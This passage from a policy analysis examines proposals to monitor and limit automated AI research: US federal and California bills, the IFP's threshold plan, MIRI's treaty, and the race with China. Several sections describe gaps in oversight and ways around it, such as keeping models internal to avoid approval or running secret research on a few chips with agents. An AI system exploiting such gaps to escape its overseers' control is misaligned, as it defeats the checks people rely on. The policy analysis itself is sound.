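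These powers would cover speed and oversight. The draft leaves the values to be set later, which makes sense for a technology that changes quickly but postpones the hardest decision. If CAISI limited the growth of capabilities to twice an earlier rate, it would need to measure that growth well enough to convince a court. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too rough for that. A limit on computing power would be easier to defend because auditors can count chips.

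In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with an earlier framework for federal regulation. It objected that there was no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI was supposed to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. It compared this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, the government still hadn't settled what counted as a reportable incident.

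Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will become 32 times as long in that period, and the tasks that models can complete will grow from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. Even if Congress passed the act on January 1, 2027, the limits would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

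The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An agent attacking a power grid would clearly qualify, but a model that makes research three times faster probably wouldn't, because the danger would come from some later model.

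Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company that wanted to avoid the process could keep its best model for internal use, have it build a successor, and apply for approval only when it was ready to sell a model. By then, the model submitted for approval might be two generations beyond the one first kept internal. The rule would give companies a reason to delay releases, and the public would know less about what the newest models can do.

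Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version she and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July provided for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Among other things, it would have required developers to explain how they consider risk before deploying a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Such reports would help a regulator notice problems, but without binding standards, the regulator would have to justify any block case by case.

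Two narrower bills would produce better information about automated research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies how much work they estimate AI completes without human review, and how they made those estimates. These figures bear more directly on the concern about oversight than the share of code written by AI does.

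The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require companies to report an unreleased model that has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". Read literally, that phrase excludes nearly all of today's automation, since an engineer or another program usually gives the agent a task. A company could have a model do most of its research under instructions without ever having to report it.

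### Proposals from Anthropic and the White House

Amodei's five principles for US legislation, published on 30 November, include his proposed waiting period as well as risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits these principles best, although it would leave CAISI to decide whether its limits should include a waiting period.

The principles are much stricter than what Anthropic had recently been showing legislators. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's later position answers some of this criticism, but principles are easier to support than statutory text,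 and Anthropic has not shown which bill it would accept.

The White House is also moving towards outside evaluation without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors and embedded evaluators could discover that a model is doing most of the work on its successor, but they could not enforce a limit until someone else set one. A later administration could also drop the arrangement. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could make evaluators a requirement for every company.

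### California's proposed speed limits

On 7 December, California's legislators introduced a bill with more specific limits. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta supports. Companies could use only a set share of their computing power for recursive self-improvement, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

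It is unclear when the limits would apply. A second article, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the Office of Emergency Services can impose them only after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. If that is right, the bill has the same weakness as the companies' own thresholds, because someone has to show that the acceleration is dangerous before anything slows down. If the limits apply from the start, the state could avoid having to show this first and could adjust the limits as it learned more.

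Becker says the bill would cover the five laboratories that are improving fastest. That could be a poor criterion. A company can improve quickly because it is catching up, as Anthropic apparently did with OpenAI, while the leading company improves more slowly. The bill would probably work better if it selected companies by how capable their best model is or how much computing power they control.

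State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a pause on the development of self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as part of a package that also includes safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns. Lawmakers would not need to choose a percentage or a number of days for a pause, but they would have to define self-improvement, which is as hard here as it was for the IDAIS red line.

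Bonta has said he does not expect Congress to pass something similar soon. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so California's limits could remain in force even if Congress passed one of them.

### The employees' letter and the IFP's reply

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the government to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response.

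The IFP thinks the first claim has empirical support, though it is less sure how much full automation would speed up progress. It considers the other two plausible but hard to measure. In response, it proposes if-then thresholds. The government and companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and how much of each would be too much. If a company exceeded a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

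This is a much weaker idea of pacing than Amodei's or Dean and Larsen's. The IFP says capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today, as long as a jump like Claude Mythos doesn't happen every day. It also worries that unprepared governments will panic after a disaster and adopt a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

For now, the IFP recommends only measures that meet five criteria:

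- They target AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
- They don't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

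The third criterion excludes nearly every real limit, because a 15% cap on capabilities research or a nine-month waiting period would sacrifice large benefits if automated research proved harmless. The IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore preparations, such as better security, stronger export controls and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. They would be useful under almost any later policy, but a government could adopt all of them without slowing any experiments.

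The IFP also wants CAISI to write guidelines that specify risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight and how companies should reallocate their resources. It presents the guidelines as a planning exercise and does not propose that anyone commit to following them. An unenforced plan could still save time in an emergency, but companies would have the same reasons as they do now to argue about whether they had crossed a threshold.

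Its position on disclosure is similarly cautious. It would legally require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but would let them decide whether to publish figures on automation itself, which regulators would need to set a threshold. Anthropic withdrew its computing data from METR's assessment, which suggests that companies will not always volunteer such figures.

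### A treaty that bans the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. The higher figure is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

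A limit on training runs would weaken as methods improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 2.7 × 10^25. MIRI would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. It would also ban research that makes cheating easier, such as ways to train a model across many scattered computers.

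The ban would apply whether people or AI systems did the research. This avoids most of the difficulty of measuring AI's contribution, because inspectors would not have to work out who had an idea, which model wrote the code, or how much faster the work went. They would still have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work, even though a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train could do the same for a dangerous one.

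Verification would begin by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. A violator running 16 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, but only about 18 days to complete one of 10^22, so small violations would be easy to hide.

Research is harder to verify because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and auditors inside some organisations. These work better when a secret project needs many people, since each of them might talk. AI agents that can work for days on their own make secret projects easier to hide. Someone with a stolen copy of a capable model might run a small research group of AI agents on a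 few chips, leaving inspectors hardly anyone to interview. MIRI acknowledges that advances in AI could undermine its agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

The IFP proposes that, before any treaty is negotiated, CAISI and industry try to solve part of the verification problem by building prototypes, including a data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. It thinks the United States could enforce limits at home without new technology, because companies fear legal action. A rival government has less to fear from legal action, so an international agreement would need stronger evidence that each side was complying. The IFP suggests starting with joint risk guidelines in the existing US dialogue with China.

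A country could also ban superintelligence alone. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would do so permanently in the United States, whereas MIRI's ban would end once development could proceed safely. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. But a law that forbids only the final product would have to specify how close a company may get to it. A company could automate all of its research and still say that it had not built superintelligence, and the ban would have failed by the time a regulator could prove otherwise.

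### The objection from competition

American laws do not slow down Chinese companies. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead and a law cuts its pace of progress by a third. If China continues at its current pace, the American lead disappears in 18 months. If China also automates its research and progresses 1.5 times as fast, the lead disappears in about seven months. Dangerous systems would still be built, but by developers outside the law's reach, who might take fewer precautions and answer to an authoritarian government.

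A treaty would not necessarily prevent this. An improvement in a training method may exist only in a few files, which satellites cannot photograph as they can missile silos. Cheating also brings a larger lead when everyone else complies. If research compounds, even a few months of secret work could give a country a lead that others cannot close. Governments that believe this will find it hardest to trust each other when a limit matters most.

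Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Under a voluntary limit, the most cautious company gives up the most progress, and customers, investors and talented researchers may move to its competitors, which would then have more influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it withdrew its promise to pause. A law that binds every company would remove this disadvantage within one country, but only if the regulator could catch companies that lied about their research.

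Delaying more advanced AI could also lead to more deaths. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If more advanced AI eventually helped prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean almost a million additional deaths. Nobody knows whether AI will do this, but the possible losses are as real as the possible disasters that a limit is meant to prevent. Defenders may also need better models to find software flaws before attackers do.

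The IFP argues that moving chips away from automated research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could use them to spread existing AI and build medical applications. This is a good argument where today's models are adequate and doctors or scientists lack access to them, but not for discoveries that would need a much better model.

### The American computing advantage

In October 2026, Parrack responded to the argument about China in a piece for the research organisation Forethought. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether the United States could do it given competition from China. He bases his answer on the United States having nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

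He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so the American laboratory's research might be 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If the United States used up some of its lead on safety and security, it could then match China's pace with only part of its computing power.

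The computing power not used for research would also be valuable. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China used half a unit for research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China. Parrack thinks this could provide several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

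Parrack adds that the drawbacks of pacing may be smaller than they seem. OpenAI had already lost weeks to months to forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the models or the methods behind them. Parrack notes that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

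His figures support a moderate cap better than a severe one. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research. If a Chinese laboratory did the same and its American counterpart had 3.5 times the chips, an American cap of about 19% would give the two equal computing power for research. Under Dean and Larsen's 15% cap, the American laboratory would have about a fifth less than the Chinese one. To have twice as much as the Chinese laboratory, it would need a cap of about 38%. Because the United States starts with a lead, it could still accept the stricter cap for a while, but its lead would shrink.

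Parrack recognises that the argument could fail in several ways. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept competing. If China's largest laboratory holds less than about 29% of the country's computing power, a pooled Chinese project would have more computing power than the leading American laboratory. The American government could respond by pooling chips too, but this would concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation, and competition law and commercial rivalry would make it difficult.

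Export controls could also fail, which would shrink the ninefold advantage while American companies were holding back. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

The United States might also lose its lead by misjudging the race. A regulator could loosen a cap if China began to catch up, but it would have to find out in time, which may be difficult if China's best models are unreleased. The IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies collect much more information about Chinese AI companies, partly to learn when their development poses an imminent risk. The agencies would have to measure the companies' pace of progress secretly and from abroad, whereas METR could make only a rough estimate of Anthropic's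 pace even with its cooperation.
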